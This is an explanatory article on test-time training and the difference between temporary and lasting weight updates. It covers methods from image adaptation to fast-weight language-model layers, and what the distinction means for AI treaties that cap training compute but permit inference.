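# Lasting and Temporary Weight Updates as a Line Between AI Training and Inference

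## What is a weight update, and when does it count as lasting?

A weight update is a change, computed from data, to a neural network's weights. The weights, also called parameters, are the numbers that determine how the network turns an input into an output. A large language model has billions of them. Training means updating the weights many times. Inference means using the network to answer queries, and in most AI systems it doesn't change the weights.

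Some systems train during inference. They run a few training steps on a query, answer with the altered weights, and then either restore the old weights or keep the new ones. A temporary update serves one query, task or session and is then discarded. A lasting update is stored, so it affects later, separate uses. The difference matters for international AI treaties because proposals for them tend to restrict training and permit inference. A treaty could count an update as training only if it lasts, a provision here called a persistence rule. Whether such a rule makes sense depends a good deal on what "lasts" means.

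### One gradient step

Training repeats a short cycle. In the forward pass, the network computes an output from an input. A loss function scores that output with a single number, which is high when the output is bad. The backward pass then works back through the network and computes, for each weight, how much the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. The list of these sensitivities is the gradient. Last, the system moves every weight a little way in the direction that lowers the loss:

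W1 = W0 − learning rate × gradient

The learning rate is a small number that the developer chooses.

For example, suppose a network has two weights, W0 = (2, 1), and its output is the first weight times the first input plus the second weight times the second input. For the input (1, 3), the output is 2 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 5. If the right answer is 4 and the loss is the squared error, the loss is 1. The gradient is twice the error times the inputs, or (2, 6). With a learning rate of 0.01, the new weights are W1 = (1.98, 0.94). The same input now gives 4.80, and the loss falls to 0.64. Large networks require far more arithmetic, but the step has the same form.

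A query doesn't come with the right answer, so a system that trains while answering needs another source for its loss. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, rotated each image given to an object-recognition network by a multiple of 90 degrees and trained the network to predict the angle. The correct angle is available because the system applied the rotation itself. A language model can be trained to predict each next word of the user's text.

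### What sits beside the weights

Many training programs compute each step from earlier gradients as well as the latest one. Adam, a popular rule for turning gradients into steps, keeps two running averages for every weight, together called the optimizer state. If a system restores its weights after a query but not these averages, the query still affects its next round of training. Sun and colleagues avoided this by setting momentum, the running average in their method, to zero.

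A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights, often with the optimizer state. The base weights are the declared, stored checkpoint from which every query or session starts. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) lists what a released model accumulates, including benchmark reports, safety reviews, integration tests and outside sign-offs, all of which refer to one specific set of weights. If those weights change permanently, these records no longer describe the model that is running.

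Training can leave the original weights unchanged and instead update an adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to the frozen model. The most common kind is the low-rank adapter, or LoRA. The adapter then holds the entire delta, meaning the difference between the updated weights and the base weights, so an operator can reset the model by removing the adapter or returning it to its starting values.

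While it answers, a language model also keeps a cache of intermediate results for the tokens (word fragments) it has already read or written, so that it doesn't have to recompute them for each new token. The cache grows and changes constantly, but it is not part of the weights, and filling it involves no loss or gradient.

### Why treaties restrict training and permit inference

Existing rules apply to training. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) surveyed the computing thresholds in the EU's AI Act, a since-revoked US executive order and Britain's emerging code of practice, and found that none places an obligation on inference.

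The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that expects superhuman AI built with present methods to end in catastrophe, has drafted a full treaty along similar lines. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. It would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP, ban further training of an existing model if that training exceeds 10^23, and put runs above 10^22 under international monitoring. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips would reach the monitoring threshold in about a week. Running existing AI services would stay legal.

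MIRI's *Summary* (2026) draws the line there partly because large training runs currently produce the most capable models. Scher and colleagues would rather limit capability directly, but nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before it exists, so they limit the amount of computation instead. They also point out that many strong models are already public. A treaty can't recall those models, but it can stop people from modifying them heavily.

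The rest of their case concerns inspection. Training with the methods of 2025 needs much faster connections between chips than inference does, so slow cables could block training and still allow inference. They also argue that checking that nobody is creating a new AI is much easier than checking that an existing one is not doing dangerous work. Their permission for inference is conditional, however, because limits on training are no longer enough once a model exists that could cause a catastrophe merely by running. They judged in August 2025 that existing models did not obviously pose that problem, but models have become much stronger since.

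A model that trains while answering falls on both sides of this line, because it is an existing model serving a customer while also performing gradient descent. The MIRI draft defines a training run as "any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters" by gradient-based or other learning methods, and sets no condition on what happens to the result. Under a literal reading, ten gradient steps on a single query are a training run, though almost certainly one far too small to reach a threshold alone. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) raises the general worry that, as models adapt more after release, the distinction between training and inference "may cease to be a reliable governance boundary."

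### The same ten steps, kept or thrown away

A hypothetical assistant takes ten gradient steps on each of 1,000 queries. Version A resets to the base weights after every query, while version B carries the altered weights forward to the next one.

Both versions have real counterparts. In their standard method, Sun and colleagues took ten gradient steps on each image, made a prediction and then discarded the updated weights. In their online method, they started each image from the weights updated on the previous one and took only one step. The example simplifies this by giving both versions of the assistant ten steps, so that they differ only in whether the weights are reset.

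For query 1, the system runs the forward and backward passes, computes a gradient, and subtracts the scaled gradient from the weights in the chip's memory. It repeats this for ten steps, then uses the altered weights to write the answer. Up to this point, versions A and B have performed identical operations on identical numbers. Version A then copies the base weights over the altered ones, or clears the adapter. Version B keeps the changes and might also save them to disk so that they survive a restart.

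From query 2 onwards, the same operations run on different numbers. The two-weight network, with one step per query instead of ten, shows how little visible difference this makes. The second query has the input (2, 1) and the right answer 3.

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Weights at the start of query 2 | (2, 1) | (1.98, 0.94) |
| Output | 5 | 4.90 |
| Gradient | (8, 4) | (7.6, 3.8) |
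| Weights used for the answer | (1.92, 0.96) | (1.904, 0.902) |
| Weights at the start of query 3 | (2, 1) | (1.904, 0.902) |

Each column takes the same multiplications and additions in the same order. For the full assistant the bookkeeping looks like this:

Version A, answering query q: W0 − learning rate × (sum of the 10 gradients from query q)

Version B, answering query q: W0 − learning rate × (sum of all 10 × q gradients so far)

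By the end, both have computed 10,000 gradients. Version A is back at W0, and version B is 10,000 steps away from it.

The two versions do have minor differences. Version A has to restore the base weights 1,000 times, although this takes very little copying with a small adapter. Version A can also process all its queries at once on separate machines, whereas version B has to process them in order, because each query starts from the weights that the last one produced. But an operator of version A may still process queries one by one, and then the schedule doesn't distinguish the two versions either.

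All this makes verification harder for outside observers. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, note that large training runs are hard to distinguish from other AI work at the chip level because both consist of basic arithmetic. Distinguishing training whose updates are kept from training whose updates are discarded looks even harder, since the arithmetic can be identical at every step. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), which is about identifying a chip's work from the electric current it draws, classes a five-second window of measurements as training if it contains at least one complete optimizer step. The definition doesn't depend on what happens to the weights afterwards, which implies that a window from either version of the assistant could qualify.

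### Four meanings of "lasting"

Researchers who study learning after release care whether changes persist, but they don't use the idea in one fixed sense. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys continual learning, the study of models that keep learning from a stream of experience. For learning during use, the survey states, "The key distinction is persistence": extra computation on one query usually leaves the system unchanged, while continual learning lets earlier inputs influence later behaviour. Yet its examples include a method that updates weights only within a single sequence of text, where "later" means later in that same sequence. A treaty would need a more precise test, and at least four properties could serve as one.

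**Duration** is how long the change exists, and it is a rather poor test of whether an update is lasting. In version B, the exact weights that follow query 7 exist only until the first gradient step of query 8, perhaps seconds later, but their influence endures. Conversely, a temporary update can take a long time to build. In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) trained an adapter on one scientific problem at a time, for 50 steps with 512 attempted solutions in each, at a cost of around $500. They wanted the best solution, and the trained weights were only a means of finding it. Judged by duration, those weights would count as more lasting than any single state of version B.

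**Reach** is how many users or queries the change affects. Yuksekgonul and colleagues contrast training on a single problem with a chatbot that its developer updates every hour from the latest news. Each version of the chatbot might be in use for only an hour, but every user gets the same version at any moment. Version B's reach could be wide or narrow, because the 1,000 queries might come from 1,000 strangers or from one person with a private copy. Wilf-Townsend (2025), in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, expects that if models develop through individual use, there will be at least as many models as users, and regulators will learn correspondingly less from an audit before release.

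**Accumulation** means that later updates build on the change. It lets many small steps add up to something like an ordinary training run. The evidence on how well it works is mixed. The online method of Sun and colleagues was still gaining accuracy after nearly 50,000 corrupted images, but all of them had the same kind of corruption. *Test-time Training for Data-efficient UCDR* (2022) reports the opposite result for an image-search task in which each query could belong to a different category and style: keeping updates worked less well than discarding them. The paper's explanation is that unrelated queries may pull the weights in different directions. *Test-Time Training on Nearest Neighbors for Large Language Models* (2023) describes a language model that resets after every test item, on the similar reasoning that accumulation would make sense only if the next item resembled the current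 one. A general-purpose assistant with a random mix of queries might therefore gain little from version B, while one that did the same job all day might gain a lot.

Some cases fall in between. The method in *RDumb* (2023) lets updates accumulate and resets the model to its initial weights at fixed intervals. If the assistant did this every 100 queries, an update from query 1 would influence the next 99 answers before being erased. "Temporary" and "lasting" both seem like fair descriptions of such an update.

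**Recoverability** is whether anyone can get the change back after a reset. Suppose the operator of version A, which looks temporary by every other criterion, quietly saves each delta before restoring the base weights. In the two-weight example, the deltas are (−0.02, −0.06) and (−0.08, −0.04). Adding both to the base weights gives (1.90, 0.90), close to version B's (1.904, 0.902). The results are this close because the steps are tiny and the network is trivial, and they would differ more after 10,000 steps in a real model. Still, Hou and colleagues describe model merging, an established family of methods that combines separately trained deltas by similar arithmetic.

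The operator may not even need to save the delta. Scher and Thiergart propose that data centres keep registries of the checkpoints, data, settings and random seed for each training run, so that an inspector can repeat the computation and check the declaration. The operator could use the same records to recover the update that version A discarded, by repeating the computation.

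## How do AI systems train on a single task and then discard the result?

Version A of the hypothetical assistant, which takes ten gradient steps on a query and then resets, uses test-time training, which updates some of a model's weights on the current input or task while the model is in use. The updated weights only need to suit the current question, while an ordinary model needs one set of weights that can handle any question. It hardly matters if the updated weights get worse at everything else, because the system soon discards them.

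Yuksekgonul and colleagues trace the idea to locally weighted regression, a statistical technique from the 1970s that fits a separate model to the data points nearest each query. Dynamic evaluation, a later version for language models, trains the model by gradient descent on a text as the model processes it.

### Adapting to one image

Sun and colleagues proposed a general version for image classifiers that gets its loss from the rotation task. The network's lower layers feed two branches, one that identifies the object and one that predicts the angle of rotation. Developers train both branches together before release. In use, the system takes a new image, makes cropped, flipped and rotated copies, and runs gradient steps on the rotation loss. These steps change the shared lower layers, so the object branch can give a different answer even though it has received no new information about what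 the object is.

Sun and colleagues proved, for a simplified class of models, that a small training step on the rotation task also helps with recognition if the gradients of the two losses point in broadly the same direction. Suppose a network has two weights, and the gradient is (2, 6) for the recognition loss and (1, 2) for the rotation loss. Multiplying the gradients entry by entry and adding the results gives 2 + 12 = 14. Because the sum is positive, a small step that lowers the rotation loss also lowers the recognition loss. If the rotation gradient were (3, −2), the sum would be 6 − 12 = −6, and the same kind of step would raise the recognition loss.

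The experiments roughly fit this account. On video frames from seven categories, a network with both branches but fixed weights averaged 42.4% accuracy, and test-time training raised that to 45.2%. Accuracy rose from 66.7% to 77.8% on ships and from 15.5% to 21.6% on dogs, but stayed at 70.2% on aeroplanes. Sun and colleagues suggest that the rotation task is less meaningful for aeroplanes.

### One adapter per puzzle

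When a task comes with worked examples, a language model can train directly on them. Akyürek, Damani and colleagues tested this in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning* (2024), using the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of visual puzzles devised by the AI researcher François Chollet. Each puzzle demonstrates an unstated rule with two to seven pairs of coloured grids, and the same rule turns the first grid into the second in every pair. The solver then gets a new grid and has two attempts to produce its partner exactly.

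For a puzzle with four demonstrations, the procedure runs as follows.

1. **Build training examples.** The system sets one demonstration aside as a practice question and leaves the other three as worked examples. Doing this with each demonstration in turn gives four practice puzzles with known answers. The system then shuffles the examples, rotates and reflects the grids and swaps their colours to make more, up to 250 in all.
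2. **Train the adapter.** A new low-rank adapter goes onto a frozen model with 8 billion weights. The system trains it on the practice puzzles twice over, two at a time, which comes to at most about 250 gradient steps. The loss counts mistakes on the answer to the practice question and also on the answers in the worked examples.
3. **Answer.** The adapted model solves several rotated and reflected versions of the real puzzle. The system turns each prediction back to the original orientation, takes a vote, and submits the two most popular grids.
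4. **Reset.** The next puzzle starts with a new adapter on the same frozen model.

On the full public evaluation set of 400 puzzles, the model scored 18.3% without this procedure and 47.1% with it. Akyürek and colleagues had already given the starting model ordinary, lasting training on synthetic puzzles. The 47.1% also includes the benefit of voting over rotated versions, so the weight updates may not account for all of the gain.

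Their second benchmark, BIG-Bench Hard, is a collection of 27 mostly verbal reasoning tasks. It gives a cleaner comparison because they used neither the rotations nor the voting. The model scored 50.5% with ten examples in its prompt and 57.8% when they trained an adapter on the same ten examples. The gain was largest on tasks such as matching parentheses, but accuracy on evaluating logical expressions fell from 85.7% to 80.4%.

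These ARC scores were impressive in 2024 but no longer are. According to Adaline Labs' *ARC-AGI In 2026*, several systems had passed 85% on the original puzzles by January 2026. High scores on ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor, took a little longer. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) reported in *ARC Prize 2025* that the top competition score on its private test was 24%, and described per-task refinement as the theme of that year. Faisal (2026) reported in *ARC Prize 2026* that the winner a year later reached 91.25%, and credited that year's progress to symbolic reasoning and test-time adaptation. Adaptation can also include methods that don't change the weights, so the result doesn't show how much gradient steps contributed. Some recent entrants do use gradient steps. For example, the system in *ARCANA* (2026) trains an adapter for 50 steps on each puzzle before its agents start work.

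### Rewards from majority votes

Both of these methods need a correct answer to train towards, either an angle of rotation or the second half of a demonstration. Reinforcement learning needs only a score. The model makes many attempts, a rule scores each one, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that attempts at a hard mathematics question with no answer key can be scored by whether they match the answer the model gives most often.

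In test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), the model writes 64 answers to each question, and the system treats the most common one as correct. Answers that match it get a reward of 1 and the rest get 0. The system then trains the model on 32 of the 64 answers. Zuo and colleagues made 10 to 80 passes over each benchmark, with more passes for smaller and harder benchmarks, using eight Nvidia A100 chips.

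After training, a mathematics model with 7 billion weights scored 40.2% on the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong American school students, up from 12.9%. Its average over four benchmarks rose from 31.1% to 54.9%, although its score on one of them, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 29.1% to 27.7%. A single answer from the trained model was right more often than a majority vote among the original model's answers, so the training did more than teach the model to repeat its most common answers.

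Part of the explanation is that a wrong majority can still produce mostly correct rewards. Suppose the right answer to a question is 7, and ten attempts give 5, 5, 5, 7, 1, 2, 3, 4, 8 and 9. The majority answer is 5, so three wrong attempts earn a reward and the one right attempt earns nothing. The other six attempts are wrong and correctly earn nothing, so six of the ten rewards are correct. On the AIME, the majority answer was right for only 37% of questions at the start of training, but 92% of the rewards were correct because the model's mistakes were spread across many different answers.

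This protection disappears when mistakes cluster on the same answer. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how a popular wrong answer can earn rewards and take a larger share of the vote in each round, and proposes using external tools to check answers before they count. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes further reports of failure and collapse. Zuo and colleagues also had runs fail when they chose the wrong settings. Their gains shrank as questions got harder. A smaller model improved by 175% on the easiest of one benchmark's five difficulty levels and by 75% on the hardest.

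TTRL trains on a whole benchmark at once and, unlike the ARC method, ends with a trained model that is useful to keep. Zuo and colleagues found that this model also improved on benchmarks it had not trained on.

### Training on one open problem

TTT-Discover, a method from Yuksekgonul and colleagues, uses reinforcement learning for a much narrower goal: beating the best known solution to a single problem. It needs a problem where a computer can grade each attempt on a continuous scale. For chip software, the reward rises as the running time falls. For a programming contest, the reward is the test score. Invalid attempts get zero.

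Paul Erdős posed one of their problems in 1955. It concerns ways to split the whole numbers from 1 to 2n into two equal-sized sets, A and B. For each split and each whole number k, one can count the pairs in which a member of A exceeds a member of B by exactly k. The task is to find the split that keeps the largest of these counts as small as possible, and the open question is what fraction of n that count approaches as n grows. A suitable step function, which is a list of numbers, proves an upper limit on the fraction, and a better list proves a tighter one.

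At each of the 50 training steps, the system picks eight earlier solutions from a store. It favours solutions that have led to good results but also tries rarely used ones. The model, OpenAI's openly available gpt-oss-120b, makes 64 attempts to improve on each. Each attempt consists of reasoning followed by a program, which the system runs for up to ten minutes to get a new step function. The system grades all 512 results, adds them to the store, and takes one gradient step on the adapter.

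The training objective also departs from ordinary reinforcement learning, which maximises the average reward. A discovery only has to happen once, so an average is the wrong target. TTT-Discover instead maximises

log of the average of e^(β × reward)

where β sets how strongly the best attempts dominate. Suppose three attempts earn rewards of 1, 2 and 3. Ordinary training compares each with the average of 2, giving −1, 0 and +1, so it discourages the worst attempt, encourages the best and leaves the middle one alone. With β = 2, the new objective gives about −0.95, −0.65 and +1.60. It now discourages the merely decent attempt as well. The system adjusts β as it goes, because a large value makes early training unstable and a small one leaves too little signal later on. A separate penalty keeps the model from drifting too far from its starting weights.

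On the Erdős problem, TTT-Discover lowered the upper limit to 0.380876. The best human result was 0.380927, and Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which searches by repeatedly prompting a frozen model, had reached 0.380924. However, gpt-oss-120b with frozen weights also beat AlphaEvolve, reaching 0.380906 in the same number of attempts, 25,600. More than a third of the improvement therefore required no weight updates.

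Chip software gives stronger evidence that training mattered. For one competition task on an H100, the best human program ran in 1,371 microseconds. Yuksekgonul and colleagues switched parts of their method off in turn:

| Weight updates | Reuse of earlier solutions | Best running time (microseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 1,203 |
| No | Yes | 2,061 |
| Yes | No | 5,274 |
| No | No | 5,352 |

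Training alone achieved almost nothing, but it cut the time by about 40% when the model could also build on its earlier solutions. All versions made the same number of attempts, but the frozen ones used less computation, since by a common rule of thumb, training on a token takes about three times as much arithmetic as generating it.

TTT-Discover also set records on a second inequality, two past programming contests and a task of cleaning up noisy genetic data. It fell short of AlphaEvolve on a third inequality and tied the record for packing circles into a square. It did not beat the best human program on a second software task.

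The algorithm returns only the best solution it has stored, and its objective doesn't require the trained weights to perform well on average. The weights may still have some value. Yuksekgonul and colleagues cite earlier work in which reinforcement learning on one mathematics problem improved a model's performance on others from the same dataset.

Other projects also use this approach. Yuksekgonul and colleagues cite AlphaProof, the DeepMind system that performed at the level of a silver medallist on the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad problems. For each test problem, it generated a series of easier variants and trained on them with reinforcement learning. *CURIO* (2026) uses TTT-Discover as a baseline and adds a signal that encourages the model to explore.

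The TTT-Discover code is public, the model it uses is free to download, and its runs used Tinker, a commercial training service from Thinking Machines. A customer of such a service can do test-time training without owning any chips, and the company providing the service operates the computers that produce the adapter.

### What it costs to train for one task

Sun and colleagues estimated that their method multiplies the time ordinary use takes by 2 × the batch size × the number of steps. With ten steps on batches of 32 altered copies, one answer would take 640 times as long. They suggested skipping the training for the roughly 80% of images whose rotation loss was already low, which would lose little accuracy. In preliminary tests, one large step did almost as well as ten small ones.

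Training a language model on a single task can take seconds or cost hundreds of dollars. At the low end, *Product of Experts with LLMs* (2025) describes an ARC system that trained an adapter for each puzzle in 12 or 51 seconds, depending on the model, on a single RTX 4090 gaming graphics card. Akyürek and colleagues needed about 12 hours to train on and answer 100 puzzles with one A100, or about 7 minutes per puzzle. The best ARC-AGI-2 entry of 2025 cost $0.20 per puzzle, according to ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the competition.

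The last column below gives compute in FLOP, the unit used for the treaty thresholds in the MIRI draft. None of these figures comes from the papers. For the ARC systems, each figure is the running time multiplied by the chip's top speed. For the reinforcement learning runs, it is 2 operations per weight for each token the model reads or writes, plus 6 more per weight for each token it trains on. All are rough upper limits.

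| Method | Training run | Time, hardware or price | Estimated FLOP, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Product of Experts with LLMs* | One puzzle, 64 passes | 51 seconds on one RTX 4090 | 2 × 10^16 |
| Akyürek and colleagues | One puzzle, about 250 steps | 7 minutes on one A100 | 1.4 × 10^17 |
| Zuo and colleagues | 30-question AIME, 80 passes | Eight A100s | 2 × 10^19 |
| Yuksekgonul and colleagues | One open problem, 50 steps | About $500 | 5 × 10^20 |

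The last figure is much too high, because it assumes that the model uses all 120 billion weights for every token, and gpt-oss-120b uses only a small fraction of them. Even so, it is a twentieth of 10^22 FLOP, the level at which the MIRI draft would start monitoring a training run. A single ARC puzzle takes tens of thousands of times less compute than that. None of these runs would trigger monitoring under a treaty that counted each run separately, whether or not the operator kept the results. That could change if inspectors added runs together, since about 75,000 puzzles by the method of Akyürek and colleagues would reach 10^22 FLOP on this estimate.

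### Which methods reset by design?

The term "test-time training" refers to when the training happens, and it now covers both systems that reset their weights after every task and systems that don't.

Several methods reset the weights as part of the procedure. The standard version of Sun and colleagues' method starts every image from the original weights. Akyürek and colleagues start every ARC puzzle with a new adapter, and the system in *Product of Experts with LLMs* returns to the same base model each time. Some methods that rewrite a small set of fast weights as the model reads also reset them. Ouyang, Cai and Hu (2026), in *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction*, restore the original weights after each sample, and *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?* (2026) describes an experiment that resets the weights for each document.

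However, the mathematics does not require these systems to reset. Akyürek and colleagues tried training one shared adapter on the examples from all the tasks together. On a test set of 80 ARC puzzles, a small model solved 29 with separate adapters and 22 with the shared one. They attribute this to ARC puzzles all looking alike to the model, which makes the different rules interfere with one another. On BIG-Bench Hard, the shared adapter did better than separate ones. The instructions there clearly distinguish the tasks, and some tasks help with others. For example, practice at logical puzzles about five objects also improved the model on puzzles about three. A company whose customers send it related, clearly labelled tasks might therefore get better results by not resetting.

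The length of a task can also vary. In the BIG-Bench Hard experiment, a task meant one type of question. An adapter trained on ten examples then answered up to 240 questions before being replaced by a new adapter for the next task. If those questions had come from 240 customers, the same update would have affected all their answers, so the word "temporary" would have fit only loosely.

Zuo and colleagues chose to start each TTRL benchmark from the original model, which makes the results easy to compare. The algorithm itself has no step that undoes the training, and they name learning from a continuous stream of data as a direction for future work.

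TTT-Discover is harder to classify. It starts every new problem from the model's initial weights, but it stops once it has returned its best solution and has no step for deleting the adapter. The ARC methods also start each task from a clean model and have no deletion step, so the old adapter can stay on a disk indefinitely.

Some work from late 2026 deliberately keeps its updates for later tasks. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) compares 14 ways for an AI agent to adapt over a stream of tasks, some of which train an adapter. It scores the agent on each task before the agent adapts to it, so an update can improve the score only by carrying over to later tasks. In *Agentic-TTT* (2026), the model manages the training. It can sort incoming queries into pools, train an adapter on a pool, load an adapter it trained earlier, or answer with the base model. The base weights never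 change in such a system, and each query can start from them, but what the model learned from one query is available for the next.

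## How does a temporary weight update differ from working memory?

An adapter trained for one ARC puzzle is easy to tell apart from a model's working memory because it is a separate set of weights that a training program produces. But in some newer language models, the working memory is itself a set of weights. These models store information from the text they process in small matrices of numbers, and at every token they update each matrix with what amounts to a step of gradient descent. They do this during ordinary inference, for every user and every prompt, so a treaty that counted every weight change as training could cover a model processing an email.

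### Reading as a gradient step

In a standard transformer, the architecture behind most language models, working memory is the cache. For each token, an attention layer uses trained matrices to compute three lists of numbers: a key, a value and a query. It stores the key and value in the cache. It then compares the query with every cached key and outputs an average of the values, weighted towards those whose keys match best. Recall is nearly perfect because the layer overwrites nothing, but each new token takes longer to process as the cache grows.

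The alternative is a memory matrix S of fixed size. Multiplying S by a key k should return the matching value v, and the loss measures how far off it is:

½‖Sk − v‖²

Write e for the error, Sk − v. If the entry in row i and column j of S rises slightly, entry i of the error rises by k_j times as much, so the loss changes at the rate e_i × k_j. The grid of all these products, written ekᵀ, is the gradient. One step of gradient descent with learning rate η then gives the delta rule:

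new S = S − η(Sk − v)kᵀ

This has the same form as the step in the two-weight network, where the gradient was also an error multiplied by an input. The table below applies the rule to three tokens, with η = 1 and a matrix that starts at zero. A semicolon separates the rows of S.

| Token | Key | Value to store | What S returns first | Error | S after the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (2, 1) | (0, 0) | (−2, −1) | [2 0; 1 0] |
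| 2 | (1, 0) | (0, 5) | (2, 1) | (2, −4) | [0 0; 5 0] |
| 3 | (0.6, 0.8) | (5, 3) | (0, 3) | (−5, 0) | [3 4; 5 0] |

Token 2 has the same key as token 1 but a new value, as when someone in a story moves an object. The step replaces the old value with the new one. With η = 0.5, S would return (1, 3), halfway between the old and new values.

Token 3 shows the drawback of a fixed size. Its key overlaps with the earlier one, so after the step the key (1, 0) returns (3, 5) instead of (0, 5). Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, point out that pairs stay separate only if their keys are at right angles to each other. The number of such keys can't exceed the number of entries in each key, which is two here.

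### Different names for similar arithmetic

Temporary weight updates are an older idea than the transformer. In the early 1990s, Jürgen Schmidhuber described pairs of networks in which one network, the programmer, rewrites the other's weights as it processes an input. The programmer's weights are called slow because they normally stay fixed after training, and the weights it rewrites are called fast.

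Schlag and colleagues showed that linear attention, a cheaper variant of attention, works in the same way. Standard attention passes the match scores through a function called softmax, which exaggerates the differences between them. Without softmax, the output for a query q is the sum of each value multiplied by the match between its key and q. The sum can be regrouped:

Σ v(kᵀq) = (Σ vkᵀ)q

The bracket on the right is a single matrix, so the layer can add vkᵀ to S at each token instead of keeping the list of keys and values. This additive rule can't correct mistakes. After tokens 1 and 2 in the example, it would return (2, 6), the sum of the old and new values. Schlag and colleagues therefore replaced it with the delta rule, in an architecture now known as DeltaNet.

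Even the additive rule counts as gradient descent if the loss is chosen to be −vᵀSk. Irie and Gershman (2025), in *Fast weight programming and linear transformers*, list it among ten update rules from recent architectures, each with a loss it reduces. Another of the ten, Gated DeltaNet, combines the delta rule with a decay that lets old contents fade.

In the test-time training layers of *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)* (2024), the memory is the weights of a small model inside the layer, which takes gradient steps on the text as it arrives. The memory can also include optimizer state. *One-Minute Video Generation with Test-Time Training* (2025) applies such layers to video and explains that the layers train a different sequence of weights for every input, even after the model is released. If the small model is linear, the layer is DeltaNet.

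"Training" is a debatable word for these temporary updates. *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention* (Liu, Elflein and colleagues, 2026) shows that a broad class of test-time training layers can be rewritten as a learned form of linear attention. It also reports behaviour that doesn't fit the usual account, in which the layer memorises pairs of keys and values. A regulator could therefore conclude from one accurate description that a layer trains during inference, and from another that it is a kind of attention.

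Released models already contain such layers. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes Alibaba's Qwen3.5, which uses full attention in a quarter of its layers and Gated DeltaNet in the rest. Each Gated DeltaNet memory matrix is 128 by 128, which takes as much space as the keys and values of 64 tokens if each key and value has 128 entries. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) cites other hybrids, including IBM's Granite 4.0 and Kimi Linear, and finds that in hybrid models the linear layers help determine what to look up and the full-attention layers retrieve it. When a model like Qwen3.5 processes a report of 100,000 tokens, each memory matrix goes through the equivalent of 100,000 delta-rule steps.

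### Training the model's own layers as it reads

DeltaNet's matrix starts at zero and is separate from the trained weights. Two recent methods instead rewrite some of the trained weights.

*End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called TTT-E2E. The model's attention covers only the latest 8,000 tokens, so it needs another way to retain information from earlier text. After every 1,000 tokens, it takes one gradient step on its prediction loss for those tokens, so a text of 128,000 tokens leads to about 128 steps. It does the same after every 1,000 tokens it generates. A transformer is a stack of blocks, each with an attention layer and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. The steps change only the MLPs in the last quarter of the blocks. In a model with 760 million weights, that is 88 million weights,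 or about 12%. Each of those blocks also has a second MLP that never changes, to protect what the model learned before release.

Ordinary training would prepare the weights badly for temporary updates, because it optimises them for use as they are. Tandon and colleagues therefore included the updates in training. The system took the gradient steps on a training text, measured the loss along the way, and then adjusted the starting weights so that the same process would produce a lower loss next time. On texts of 8,000 tokens, this training took 3.4 times as long as training a standard transformer.

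The largest TTT-E2E model had 3 billion weights. It predicted text better than a full-attention transformer of the same size at every length up to 128,000 tokens, and at that length it processed text 2.7 times faster on an H100. Mamba 2 and Gated DeltaNet, which also have fixed-size memories, fell behind as texts got longer. But TTT-E2E was very poor at recalling details. When asked to find one number in a text of 128,000 tokens, full attention succeeded 86% of the time and TTT-E2E 5% of the time. Tandon and colleagues attribute this to compression, which drops details that seem irrelevant.

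The weight updates may not fully explain the better predictions. Most of the advantage over full attention came from the early part of each text, and some of it appeared in the first 1,000 tokens, before any update. Tandon and colleagues suggest that the starting weights can specialise in the text immediately ahead because later updates will adapt them to the rest. If so, the benefit comes partly from the lasting training that prepared the model for temporary updates.

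*In-Place Test-Time Training* (Feng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a method designed to work with existing models. An MLP in these models contains three weight matrices. In-Place TTT freezes the first two and uses the last as fast weights. The model processes a chunk of 512 to 1,024 tokens with the current matrix, updates the matrix, and moves on to the next chunk. The update follows the additive rule from linear attention, with a value built from upcoming tokens in the chunk so that the matrix stores information useful for prediction. At the end of a document, the matrix returns to its pretrained state.

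In-Place TTT keeps full attention and adds temporary weight updates. Feng and colleagues gave two copies of Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion weights, the same further training on about 35 billion tokens, one with In-Place TTT and one without. They then compared the two copies on RULER, a set of synthetic tests of how well models use long texts. The updates raised the score from 74.3% to 78.7% at 64,000 tokens and from 74.8% to 77.0% at 128,000, but the score fell slightly at 4,000 tokens, from 96.6% to 96.1%. Models with 8 and 14 billion weights gained 2.1 and 2.7 points at 64,000 tokens.

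Later tests were less favourable. Ouyang and colleagues compared methods using the same data and computation, and found that In-Place TTT did no better on RULER than the released models. Their own version, which stores the model's internal state at the next token, gained 2.9 to 4.1 points. In *Select-TTT*, Wu, Gao and colleagues (2026) tried In-Place TTT on questions about long chat histories, and accuracy rose only from 33.4% to 33.6%. They suspected that irrelevant passages were obscuring the useful ones, because every chunk changes the weights equally strongly. When they used a higher learning rate for the chunks that contained the answer, accuracy rose to 37.8%. When they raised the rate for the other chunks instead, accuracy eventually fell to 29.6%.

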